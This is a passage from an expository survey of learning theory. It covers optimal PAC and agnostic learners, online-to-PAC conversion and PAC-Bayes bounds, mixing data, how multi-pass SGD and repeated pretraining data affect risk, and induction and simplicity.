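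This bound holds only in expectation, and some one-inclusion predictors have a high risk on too many samples. Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues solved this problem in *Optimal PAC Bounds without Uniform Convergence* (2023) by training a one-inclusion predictor on the first t examples, for each t in the second half of the sample, and combining the predictors by majority vote. The risk is then of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. As in the conversion, each predictor is tested on the next example before that example is used for training. But the bound on the errors comes from the random order of the examples rather than from worst-case regret, so the method also works for classes of infinite Littlestone dimension.

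*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) achieves the same rate with a simpler method, which splits the sample into three parts, runs ERM on each, and takes a majority vote. In the station example, the vote labels a station "working" unless at least two of the three hypotheses label it otherwise. ERM's extra logarithm therefore comes from outputting a single hypothesis, and combining three is enough to remove it.

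*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts that ERM is optimal up to a constant factor in the agnostic case. This holds only in the worst case over all distributions, in which the best hypothesis errs often. In *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) prove that when the lowest risk in the class, τ, is small but not too close to zero, every proper learner can have an excess risk of order √(τ·d·ln(1/τ)/n). An improper learner can remove the factor ln(1/τ). Ignoring constants, this factor multiplies the number of examples needed by about 4.6 if the best hypothesis errs on 1% of examples, and by about 1.6 if it errs on 20%.

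The improper algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues still uses ERM. It searches for two nearly optimal hypotheses that disagree on many examples. Wherever they disagree, one of them is wrong, so they make fewer errors where they agree. The algorithm repeats this search within the region of agreement, then uses ERM to choose one hypothesis for the examples on which the two hypotheses in every pair agree and another for the rest.

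This algorithm is not optimal when τ is very small. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives one that is optimal for every τ, up to a constant factor. It adapts one-inclusion predictors to the agnostic case and averages those trained on the first t examples, for t in the second half of the data used for training. A majority vote could have twice the best risk, so the algorithm uses ERM on fresh data to choose the cut-off between yes and no. The constant in the bound is 7·10⁸, so the theorem settles the rate but gives no useful guarantee for samples of ordinary size.

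### How much computation each route needs

One pass of online gradient descent computes n gradients, one for each example. Computing the gradient of the training error once takes as much work, because it averages over all n examples. For convex Lipschitz losses, the regret bound shows that after T steps using this full gradient, the training error of the averaged vector is within BL/√T of the minimum. With B = L = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound guarantees a precision of 0.01 after 10,000 steps, or 100 million example gradients. The single pass uses 10,000 example gradients and has an expected excess risk of at most 0.01. Better solvers narrow this gap. For least squares with k coefficients, computing the exact minimiser takes about nk² operations if n is larger than k, compared with about nk for one pass.

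In logistic regression, lower regret can require much more computation. Di Gennaro and colleagues compare the following algorithms. The numbers are for d = B = 10 and n = 10,000, and ignore constants and, for running time, logarithms:

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Value | Total running time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | B√n | 1,000 | n | 10⁴ |
| AIOLI, which uses quadratic approximations | dB·ln n | 920 | nB² | 10⁶ |
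| Exponential weights, Gaussian starting weights | d·ln(Bn) | 115 | B³n⁵ | 10²³ |
| Exponential weights, uniform starting weights | d·ln(Bn) | 115 | B¹⁸n³⁷ | 10¹⁶⁶ |

Exponential weights takes so long because it averages the forecasts of infinitely many vectors, and the algorithm approximates this average by random sampling. Starting with Gaussian weights makes the sampling easier. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that a fixed number of samples per round worked well on three datasets. Fixing the number reduces the running time to order n², but the proof does not cover this version.

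For finite classes, Hedge updates a weight for every hypothesis in every round. With 1,000 rain rules and 10,000 days, that is 10 million updates, which is easy. But rectangles can label 1,000 points in up to about 42 billion different ways, and Hedge would need a weight for each. Even for thresholds, a direct implementation of Hedge updates every threshold's weight in every round, while ERM only needs to sort the examples by pressure and go through them once.

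Suppose each example consists of 100 yes/no readings, and each hypothesis says yes if an odd number of readings in some fixed set are yes. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of these "parity" hypotheses. Hedge's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 589, or 0.059 per round, but Hedge would have to maintain about 10³⁰ weights, one per hypothesis. If some parity is always right, each example is a linear equation, and solving these equations quickly gives an ERM. This method fails when the labels contain random errors. Cryptographers have based encryption schemes on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from noisy labels.

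An efficient online learner with low regret on this class would refute that assumption. The conversion adds little computation, so an efficient agnostic online learner gives an efficient agnostic PAC learner. If no efficient agnostic PAC learner exists, no efficient agnostic online learner does either. The hardness result must cover improper learners, because a proof that it is hard to find the hypothesis with the lowest training error does not rule out an efficient online learner that predicts with a function outside the class.

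### Using ERM inside an online learner

For some classes, an efficient ERM algorithm exists even though the class is far too large to list. An online learner could call this algorithm as a subroutine, or "oracle", but in general the speedup is limited. Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren showed in 2016 that, even if an oracle instantly returns the best of N experts so far, achieving low regret on every sequence can still take total time of order √N, which is about 10¹⁵ for 2¹⁰⁰ experts.

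An oracle helps more if the examples arrive in random order. In *From Average Sensitivity to Small-Loss Regret Bounds under Random-Order Model*, Sakaue and Yoshida (2026) let an opponent choose the examples but not their order. In each round, the learner runs approximate ERM on the examples so far and uses the result for the next one. The method works if deleting a random past example barely changes the ERM output, because in random order the newest example is equally likely to be any of those seen so far.

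This stability usually requires some loss of precision. Let C⋆ be the lowest total loss in hindsight, and suppose that when the algorithm comes within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum, its instability adds about 1/ε³ to the regret. The imprecision adds about εC⋆. The best ε is therefore about C⋆^(−1/4), which gives regret of order C⋆^(3/4), up to logarithms. Sakaue and Yoshida apply the method to problems such as clustering, where the loss need not be convex.

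An online learner that calls ERM can also solve i.i.d. problems that go beyond ordinary PAC learning. In *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026), the predictor must do nearly as well as the best hypothesis for each of many overlapping groups, such as coastal and mountain stations. The best hypothesis can differ between groups, so one run of ordinary ERM is not enough. The algorithm makes polynomially many ERM calls with different weights on the examples and averages the resulting online predictors. The proof combines a regret bound with uniform convergence over the groups and hypotheses.

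## Can regret also explain learners that do minimise training error?

The online-to-batch conversion gives a guarantee only for the online learner's own hypotheses. A weather service that runs ERM still needs a reason to expect its rule's low training error to carry over to new days. In 2023, Lugosi and Neu showed that a regret bound can provide that reason. Their method, online-to-PAC conversion, bounds the generalisation gap of any learner by comparing its output with an imaginary online player. In this section, the gap is the risk minus the training error, so it is positive when the learner overfits.

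### The generalisation game

Let the n examples be independent draws from D. In round t of the game:

1. The player picks a probability distribution Pₜ over H, using only examples 1 to t − 1.
2. Example t arrives and gives every hypothesis h the cost cₜ(h) = ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ) − L(h), which is its loss on the example minus its risk.
3. The player pays cₜ(Pₜ), the average cost of a hypothesis drawn from Pₜ.

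The player may know D, and therefore every risk L(h), but it cannot see future examples.

Write the learner's output as a distribution Q over H. ERM puts all of Q on one rule, while a randomised learner may spread it over several. The player's regret against Q is Σ cₜ(Pₜ) − Σ cₜ(Q), and Lugosi and Neu prove that

gap of Q = (regret against Q)/n − (1/n) Σ cₜ(Pₜ).

Over n rounds, the total cost of a hypothesis h is n·L̂(h) − n·L(h), so Σ cₜ(Q) equals −n times the gap of Q. Putting this into the definition of regret and dividing by n gives the identity. Since this is only algebra, the identity holds even though Q depends on all n examples.

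As in the proof of the ordinary conversion, the player chooses Pₜ before example t arrives, so its expected cost is zero in every round and the last term has mean zero. The expected gap therefore equals the expected regret divided by n, so it is small if some algorithm has low regret on every sequence of costs.

With 1,000 of the earlier coin-flipping rules and 10,000 days, the luckiest rule has a training error below 1/2, so its total cost is negative, while the player's expected total is zero. Exponential weights has regret of at most 186 on these costs, so on average the luckiest rule's training error is at most 0.019 below its risk.

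This argument does not require running exponential weights, which would be impossible without knowing D. The player's strategy hardly matters, because the identity holds for every player. A player that picked the same distribution in every round would have the same regret, up to the mean-zero terms. The proof uses a good algorithm only because its regret is easy to bound. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) uses the same kind of argument to construct confidence sets for the parameters of statistical models.

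The ordinary conversion compares the online learner with h⋆ and bounds that learner's own excess risk, so using it requires running the online learner. The generalisation game compares the player with Q, which depends on the sample, and bounds only the generalisation gap. A learner that ignores its data has an expected gap of zero but may still predict badly. Proving that a learner has low risk therefore also requires low training error, which ERM ensures.

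### PAC-Bayes bounds from exponential weights

David McAllester introduced PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s. They limit the gap by how far Q is from a "prior" distribution P₁, chosen before the sample arrives. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(Q‖P₁) = Σ Q(h)·ln(Q(h)/P₁(h)), summing over h in H.

It is zero if Q equals P₁. If P₁ gives N rules equal probability and Q picks a single one, it is ln N.

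To derive such a bound, let the player use exponential weights with starting weights P₁(h). The proof again tracks the total weight, which starts at 1.

- **Lower bound.** The final total is the sum of P₁(h)·exp(−η × total cost of h) over all h. By Jensen's inequality, its logarithm is at least −η·Σ cₜ(Q) − KL(Q‖P₁).
- **Upper bound.** The costs lie between −1 and 1, an interval twice as long as for ordinary losses. Hoeffding's lemma therefore gives η²/2 per round instead of η²/8, and the logarithm is at most −η·Σ cₜ(Pₜ) + nη²/2.

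Together these show that the regret against Q is at most KL(Q‖P₁)/η + ηn/2. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits the mean-zero term. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap of Q ≤ KL(Q‖P₁)/(ηn) + η/2 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This holds for every Q at once, without a union bound over H, because the only random event in the proof concerns the player.

The player can do better by using the risks. It knows the −L(h) part of the next cost before each round, so it can multiply each weight by exp(η·L(h)) when it chooses Pₜ. The same calculation then gives η/8, the constant in Lugosi and Neu's tuned bound, instead of η/2. With the best η, the first two terms add up to √(KL(Q‖P₁)/(2n)).

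A direct proof by Olivier Catoni, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) presents, does not use regret and gives a slightly better result, η/8 + (KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(1/δ))/(ηn). The table compares the limits on the gap for 20,000 days and δ = 0.05, with equal prior probabilities and the best η for each row:

| Learner's output | KL divergence | Regret proof | Catoni's proof | Union bound |
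|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM's choice from 1,000 rules | 6.9 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Random choice from the best 100 of 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Random choice from the best 100,000 of a million | 2.3 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.021 |

For ERM, the PAC-Bayes bounds are no better than the bound obtained by counting the rules in the class. They help when many rules do about equally well and the learner spreads its choice over them, because the bounds then no longer depend on the size of the class.

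The best η depends on the KL divergence, which the player cannot know in advance if it varies with the sample. Lugosi and Neu handle this with a union bound over a grid of values of η, which adds a term of order √(ln ln n/n). They also show that online algorithms without a learning rate avoid this term but give larger constants. McAllester's own bound needs no η. *A PAC-Bayesian bound for Lifelong Learning* (2013) quotes a form of it that limits the gap in the second row to 0.021.

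These bounds also apply to Hedge itself. Because Hedge is a form of follow the regularised leader, its shares Q after n rounds minimise the training error plus KL(Q‖P₁)/(ηn), where P₁ gives every rule equal probability. This Q does at least as well on that penalised objective as putting all the weight on h⋆, so its expected excess risk is at most √(ln N/(2n)). For 1,000 rules and 10,000 days this is 0.019, the same bound as the ordinary conversion gives for Hedge's averaged forecast.

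By treating Hedge as a learner that minimises a penalised training error, the PAC-Bayes argument covers the last hypothesis, which the ordinary conversion does not. Both regret and the minimisation of penalised training error can therefore explain Hedge's low risk.

Other online algorithms give other bounds. Using a version of exponential weights that adapts to small losses, Lugosi and Neu bound the risk of a learner with zero training error by 4·(KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(1/δ))/n. For ERM on the 1,000 rules and 20,000 days, this is 0.002. With follow the regularised leader, other measures of distance between Q and P₁ replace the KL divergence. Averaging over samples and choosing the best prior bounds the expected gap by √(I/(2n)), where I, the mutual information between the sample and the output, measures how much the output reveals about the sample.

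### What the identity cannot explain

The KL divergence can be infinite even when the learner's gap is small. For example, a continuous prior on the pressure thresholds gives each individual threshold probability zero, so the bound is infinite for ERM even though ERM learns thresholds easily.

Lugosi and Neu avoid this problem by pairing each training example with a second draw from D. A coin toss decides which of the two the learner trains on. The player may see all the pairs in advance but not the tosses, and the cost compares a hypothesis's losses on the two members of a pair. With 20,000 pairs there are 40,000 points, which thresholds can label in only 40,001 ways. If the player starts with equal weights on these labellings, the KL divergence is at most 10.6, and ERM's expected gap is at most about 0.033. Classical proofs of uniform convergence count labellings in much the same way, so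 for thresholds the game gives a different proof of why ERM generalises but doesn't identify a new reason.

When ERM overfits, every player has large regret against it. In the convex problem with missing readings, for example, an ERM can have a gap of 1/2, and every player's regret against it is then about n/2. The identity still holds, but it only restates the large gap as large regret.

One-pass SGD has the opposite problem in the construction by Koren and colleagues, where its training error is far above its risk and the gap is therefore a large negative number. A nonnegative upper bound on the gap is still correct, but adding it to the training error cannot show that the risk is low. Koren and colleagues conclude that the only known explanation for SGD's low risk here is its classical analysis, which bounds the risk directly through regret.

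Bounds of this type can also fail when gradient descent does generalise. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) notes that on some convex problems the PAC-Bayes bounds, the mutual-information bounds and several of their variants all stay above a constant however large the sample is. This happens because the output of gradient descent reveals too much about the sample, even though this does not hurt its performance on new data.

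### When the examples depend on each other

Wet days cluster, so the weather service's examples are not independent. The identity still holds if risk means expected loss under the long-run distribution of the weather, because it is algebraic. But the player's costs no longer have mean zero. After a wet week, the player can guess which rules will do well tomorrow and favour them.

The argument can be repaired if the dependence fades with time, a property called mixing. Roughly, a mixing coefficient φ(k) measures how much the distribution of the weather k days ahead, given everything so far, can differ from the long-run distribution. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi, 2024) pairs the player's distribution from round t with the cost in round t + τ. By then the example is almost independent of what the player knew, so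 the expected cost is close to zero, with an error proportional to φ(τ + 1).

Regret, however, involves the cost in round t, so the player's distribution must not change much over τ rounds. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that exponential weights meets this condition if the loss changes gradually with both the hypothesis and the example. Earlier work required the learner itself to be similarly stable, but here only the imaginary player has to be, so the bound covers any learner, including ERM.

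A longer wait τ reduces the dependence but adds terms that grow with τ. If φ falls exponentially, a wait of about ln n rounds is enough. With η = 1/√n, the bound on the gap is then of order (KL(Q‖P₁) + ln n)/√n, ignoring the dependence on δ.

Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024) found a simpler fix at about the same time in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*. Their player sees each example after a delay, so its choice in round t depends only on examples up to t − d. It handles the delay by running d copies of an ordinary online algorithm, each used every d-th round. The resulting bound is roughly what n/d independent examples would give, plus a term for the dependence that remains after d rounds.

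Suppose the dependence in the weather shrinks by a factor of e every three days. With 20,000 days of data, a delay of 30 days makes the remaining dependence negligible, but the bound is then as loose as it would be with only about 667 independent days. For the random choice from the best 100 of 1,000 rules, this raises the limit on the gap from 0.016 to 0.089.

Slow decay weakens the bound far more. If the remaining dependence falls only like 1/d, the best delay gives a bound of order n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reducing the bound to 0.01 then takes a million examples instead of 10,000.

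Both groups claim to have the better bound. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that dependence multiplies the KL term in the delayed bound of Abélès and colleagues but only adds a term to their own. This advantage comes from fixing η at 1/√n. The added term is proportional to η, so tuning η to the KL divergence makes both bounds of order √(KL(Q‖P₁)·ln n/n) when the dependence decays exponentially. The delayed bound then looks preferable, because it requires neither a stable player nor a gradually changing loss.

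To use either, the service would have to know how fast the dependence decays. Chatterjee and colleagues note that there is no practical way to find this rate for an unknown process without further assumptions. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) estimates the strength of the dependence from the data for Markov chains (processes in which the next state depends only on the current one) with finitely many states.

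*Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (Banerjee and Alquier, 2026) avoids estimating it. The paper considers processes that restart from time to time, so that what happens after a restart is independent of what came before. If every dry day were such a restart, the stretches between dry days would be independent of each other, and the service could use their observed lengths in the bound. With an average stretch of m days, n days give about as much information as n/m independent ones, and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The bound still has an unknown term for unusually long stretches, but it is negligible if these are rare enough.

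## Does the argument apply to how neural networks are trained?

A neural network is a predictor with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions, and developers train it with variants of SGD. A network trained in one pass over fresh data is an online learner. However, its loss is not a convex function of its weights, so only part of the conversion argument applies.

### What a single pass guarantees

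In a single pass over i.i.d. data, the network's loss on each new example is an unbiased estimate of its current risk. This is step 1 of the conversion proof, and it holds for any network and any update rule because it does not use convexity. Developers usually train on batches, but the same reasoning applies if the software records each batch's losses before updating the weights. The training loss in a single-pass run then also measures performance on unseen examples.

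*OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a run of this kind, in which a language model learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model trained on 400 billion tokens from a collection of about 450 billion, so no document came up twice. The training text consisted of about 98 million windows of 4,096 tokens each. If the windows were independent, progressive validation could bound the model's average error rate over the run to within 0.00012, with 95% confidence.

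The windows are not quite independent, because a long document fills several of them. The developers also left in near-duplicates that occur in two of the main sources. The model may therefore have trained on a near copy of a text before its first test on it, which would make its score better than on new text.

These scores estimate the network's risk, but not its excess risk over the best setting of the same weights. A bound on excess risk needs low regret, and the regret proof for gradient descent requires convexity. Suppose every example has the same loss curve, with two valleys whose lowest points are 0.2 and 0. A learner that starts in the shallower valley and takes small steps stays there. Its recorded losses and its risk both approach 0.2, but its regret grows by about 0.2 per round.

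Low regret is still possible in principle. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and Hedge could treat each one as an expert. For losses between 0 and 1, its average regret after a billion examples would be at most 0.075. But Hedge would have to update a number for every setting, so the obstacle is computation rather than data.

Training error is no more reliable a guide to risk here than in convex problems, where one-pass SGD can have a training error far above its risk. Koren and colleagues prove that when the risk is convex but the individual losses are not, one-pass SGD can have a training error that is below its risk by a constant, even though its excess risk is of order 1/√n.

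### What a second pass breaks

The conversion proof covers only the first pass over the data, and the guarantee can fail after that. Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that in convex problems with the usual learning rate of order 1/√n, a second pass can raise the excess risk from order 1/√n to a constant.

More generally, let T be the total number of steps and η the learning rate. After one pass, the worst-case excess risk is of order 1/(ηn) + η. From the end of the second pass until about the nth pass, it is of the larger order 1/(ηT) + η√T. The table evaluates these formulas for n = 10,000 examples, ignoring constants.

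| Passes | Learning rate | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.01 | constant |
| 2 | 0.0006 (the best for two passes) | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |

The proof again uses Feldman's random sets of directions. During the first pass, the learner stays near zero, but its weights record the examples. At the start of the second pass, this record determines a direction that is in none of the n examples, and a kink in the loss lets the learner move towards it. The second pass reuses the same n examples, so none of them pushes the learner back, although a fresh example would contain the direction with probability 1/2. This could not have happened during the first pass, because about half of the examples still to come would have contained any direction the learner moved towards.

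The theorem holds for any order of the examples in each pass, including a fresh shuffle every time. But the constant is tiny. For 34 or more passes, the proof only guarantees that the excess risk is at least about 0.00004, and the bound for a single pass doesn't fall below that until about five billion examples. The theorem establishes how the risk scales, but it doesn't show that a second pass noticeably increases the risk at ordinary sample sizes.

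Repeating examples does not always cause overfitting, even in the worst case. A learner that draws n times with replacement from its n examples uses only about 63% of them, some more than once. Koren and colleagues prove a bound of 20BL/√n on its excess risk if earlier vectors get more weight in the average.

Their proof uses the fact that draw t is a new example with probability at least 1 − (t − 1)/n. The conversion argument covers the new examples. For the repeated ones, the stability of regularised ERM implies that no vector can do much better than the best vector w⋆ on the examples drawn so far. The weights in the average decrease with the chance of a new example, so the later vectors, for which the draws were mostly repeats, count for little.

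This protection does not last, because Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that the learner can overfit as badly as with ordinary passes after about n ln n draws, when it has probably seen the whole sample. For 10,000 examples, that is about 92,000 draws. Neither theorem shows what happens between n and n ln n draws.

Shuffled passes can also be worse than random draws at reducing the training error itself. Koren and colleagues show that after four shuffled passes over 10,000 examples, the training error can still be about 0.035 above the minimum, whatever the learning rate. With 40,000 random draws instead, it comes within about 0.005 of the minimum. Both figures ignore constants.

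### Long runs and smoother losses

Full gradient descent uses every example in every step, so no example is fresh after the first step. With n examples, it can still reach an excess risk of order 1/√n by taking n² steps with a learning rate of n^(−3/2). For 10,000 examples, this means 100 million steps with a learning rate of one millionth.

Burla and Livni prove that training for much longer can do harm. When ηT is above √n, there are convex problems in 6n dimensions where the excess risk is at least of order √(ηT/n^(3/2)), until this bound reaches a constant. Running the example for 100 times as many steps at the same learning rate raises the lower bound from 0.01 to 0.1, ignoring constants. The best known upper bound, η√T + ηT/n, would then be about 1.1, so it is still uncertain how much harm long training can do. Before this result, the known examples of such overfitting needed a number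 of steps exponential in n.

These lower bounds require losses with kinks. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave the corresponding question for smooth losses open, and the bound of Burla and Livni does not cover them either. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) proves a more favourable result for some convex problems. It shows that SGD with momentum, which also carries over part of the previous steps, has an excess risk of order 1/√n after any number of passes, if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to the length of training. With kinked losses, the excess risk could still be constant after a few passes at that learning rate, so the theorem must depend on better-behaved losses.

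In linear regression, repeating the data can even be necessary. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that, for a family of learning-rate schedules, one-pass SGD has an excess risk of at least order κd/n, where d is the number of coefficients and κ is the ratio of the steepest to the flattest curvature of the risk. Many passes remove the factor κ, which can be arbitrarily large. SGD learns too slowly in the flat directions to fit them in one pass, but with many passes it approaches the ERM solution, which predicts well in this problem.

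The theory is much less complete for non-convex models. In *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, Fan and Wang (2026) derive the exact course of multi-pass SGD for one such family as sample size and dimension grow together. They find that SGD may settle in local minima whose statistical properties differ from those of the minima that full gradient descent finds. They also note that one-pass training is far better understood than multi-pass training.

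### How much language models repeat their data

Pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, is often close to a single pass over the data, but developers of recent models repeat some sources on purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a typical compromise, in which the developers first removed duplicates, reducing 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. They then discarded low-quality text and repeated the best text up to seven times. The final mixture has about 6 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of 9 trillion, yet it contains three times as many tokens of code as the pool does and over four times as many from mathematical web pages.

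Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, report heavier repetition. For the first phase of training, they expanded 16.35 trillion tokens to 23.05 trillion by repeating high-quality sources, mostly two to six times. The plan repeats one scarce collection of German web text 8.4 times. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, call repetition over several passes "already widespread".

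A model's loss on a document is a fair test only the first time the model encounters it. Developers could therefore keep using progressive validation by scoring only first encounters. They would have to weight the sources separately, because frequently repeated sources run out of new documents early.

Changing the data mixture during training also departs from the i.i.d. assumption. In the second phase, Droste and colleagues raised the share of German from 7.2% to 15.3% and cut English web text from 50.3% to 36.4%. The training loss dropped sharply at the switch, which they attribute to the change of data. The losses before and after the switch estimate risk under different distributions, so the drop does not show that the model suddenly improved. The developers shuffled the data within each phase, so the single-pass argument comes closer to applying there.

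### What repeated data are worth

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi compared the two kinds of training in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020). They trained an image classifier for 100 passes over 50,000 images, and an identical one for a single pass over 5 million images, so both took the same number of steps. The two classifiers' errors on new images stayed close until the first had nearly fitted its training images. These experiments on image classifiers suggested, but did not prove, that a network which learns quickly from fresh data will also do well with repeated data, as long as it doesn't fit the repeated data too soon.

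Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, made a similar comparison for language models with 23 million to 361 million weights. They found that a token in the second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. In runs with up to 20 training tokens per weight, repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four to five passes. With 300 tokens per weight, this takes about ten passes.

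They also measured how much worse a repeated run is than a run of the same length on fresh data. The difference in loss on new text is roughly

0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (passes − 1) × (number of weights)/(number of distinct tokens).

For a model with 200 million weights and 2 billion distinct tokens, four passes added about 0.006 bits per byte to the loss and sixteen added about 0.031. Of the runs that repeated data and had a one-pass run on the same amount of distinct data for comparison, about a quarter did worse than the one-pass run. Nearly all of these had very large z.

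In these experiments, a second pass over the data is almost as good as fresh data, even though it can ruin the learner's performance in a worst-case convex problem. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns specially built losses. But the measurements don't follow from any of the convex theorems, and they cover fairly small models.

The effect of repetition depends on its order as well as on the number of passes. With the same number of passes, training on one part of the data several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, far more than repetition usually does.

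Findings differ on whether larger models tolerate more repetition. Lovelace and colleagues found that larger models overfit faster, but *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the best number of repetitions for mathematical text rises with model size. Chai and Xiong offer a plausible explanation. If the amount of distinct data is fixed, the best number of passes falls from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. If the data grow with the model, as in the experiments on mathematical text, larger models no longer have this disadvantage. In those experiments, the kind of text matters more than model size.

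Lovelace and colleagues also tested their rule for choosing a model's size and number of training passes. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation, their rule gave 2.2 billion weights and three passes, while a rule that treats repeated tokens as fresh gave 700 million weights and ten passes. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7 on new text, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better.

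Regularisation reduces overfitting. A common form is weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and, in plain gradient descent, is equivalent to penalising their squared length. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times their standard weight decay reduces the overfitting term by about 70%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best weight decay was 30 times standard practice. Combining it with larger models, repeated passes and averaging several networks reduced the data requirement by a factor of 5.17 in experiments with 200 million tokens. A squared-length penalty provably prevents overfitting in convex problems. For networks, the benefit has been observed consistently but not proved.

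### Learning rates and averaging

Online learning theory has shaped several of the optimisers that developers use. AdamW, which Droste and colleagues used, descends from AdaGrad, which John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer derived from regret bounds in 2011. AdamW's immediate predecessor, Adam, was published with a regret proof for convex losses. In 2018, Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found an error in that proof and gave a simple convex problem on which Adam fails to converge to the best solution. Adam remained popular because it worked well on neural networks, which the proof had never covered.

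The conversion outputs an average of all the vectors, but developers usually keep the last one and lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Near a kink, a learner with a constant learning rate keeps jumping from one side of the minimum to the other. Averaging cancels these jumps, and lowering the learning rate makes them smaller.

*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling for Large Model Training* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) studies a bound on the risk of the last vector in convex problems. For a constant learning rate, the bound contains an extra logarithmic factor, and it is a theorem that following the constant rate with a linear decrease removes this factor. Schaipp and colleagues also observed that the bound, plotted over the course of training, closely resembles the loss curves of real language models, including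 the rapid fall when the learning rate starts to decrease. Using the bound to choose learning rates for longer runs improved the training of models with 124 million and 210 million weights.

The German–English model followed a schedule of this type, with a constant learning rate for 20 trillion tokens and then a hundredfold decrease over 5 trillion. It is poor evidence for the theory, however, because the data also changed when the decrease began. A further decrease to zero brought no clear benefit on benchmarks, and the developers discarded it.

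Defazio, Yang and colleagues (2024) removed the planned decrease altogether in *The Road Less Scheduled*. Their "schedule-free" method is based on a different online-to-batch conversion. In its simplest form, a vector vₜ takes the gradient steps, and w̄ₜ is the average of v₁, …, vₜ. The learner computes each gradient at w̄ₜ rather than at vₜ. Let Gₜ be the slope of the risk at w̄ₜ, and let u be any fixed vector of length at most B. If the risk is convex, the tangent inequality gives

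L(w̄ₜ) − L(u) ≤ ⟨Gₜ, w̄ₜ − u⟩ and L(w̄ₜ) − L(w̄ₜ₋₁) ≤ ⟨Gₜ, w̄ₜ − w̄ₜ₋₁⟩.

Multiply the second inequality by t − 1 and add it to the first. Because t·w̄ₜ = (t − 1)·w̄ₜ₋₁ + vₜ, the result is

t·L(w̄ₜ) − (t − 1)·L(w̄ₜ₋₁) − L(u) ≤ ⟨Gₜ, vₜ − u⟩.

When we sum this over n rounds, all the risks on the left cancel except n·L(w̄ₙ) and n·L(u). Each example is fresh, so the expected sum on the right is the expected regret of the vectors vₜ on linear losses, which is at most BL√n. The expected excess risk of w̄ₙ is therefore at most BL/√n, the same bound as for the ordinary conversion.

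The practical method computes gradients at a point between vₜ and the average w̄ₜ, usually much closer to the average. The theorem covers every such point, but it still requires convexity and a learning rate that depends on n. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. A schedule-free version of AdamW won the self-tuning track of the 2024 AlgoPerf competition, which measures how quickly training methods reach a target accuracy on a range of networks.

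## What does the result say about induction and evidence?

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we cannot justify it without circularity. Logic alone does not rule out that the future will differ from the past, and arguing that induction will work because it has worked before is itself induction. Learning theory does not solve this problem, but it makes clear what a method of induction achieves and which assumptions it requires.

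### Induction as fitting past cases

In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni used statistical learning theory to study induction. They treated ERM as a form of enumerative induction, which infers, for example, that all ravens are black because all observed ravens were. The reasoner starts with a class of rules and adopts the one that best fits past cases. On this reading, the fundamental theorem shows that enumerative induction is reliable for yes/no questions exactly when the class has finite VC dimension.

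Sterkenburg derives a preference for simplicity from the same theorem. Anyone who wants guarantees that excess risk will be low and that training errors will be close to risks must use a class of finite VC dimension. So if we should want these guarantees, we should keep the class simple, meaning that it cannot fit too many different patterns. This argument does not assume that the world is simple. A class with a single rule has the strongest guarantee but leaves nothing to learn, so we cannot just choose the simplest class.

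Simplicity here is a property of classes rather than individual rules, so a class of a thousand very complicated rain rules has the same guarantee as a class of a thousand simple ones. Sterkenburg quotes Judea Pearl, who noticed in 1978 that the role of simplicity in such results was "only incidental". Harman and Kulkarni preferred to call VC dimension an alternative to simplicity, because the class of sine curves has infinite VC dimension despite having only one parameter. Sterkenburg replies that a class which can fit any pattern is complex in a natural sense, however few parameters it has.

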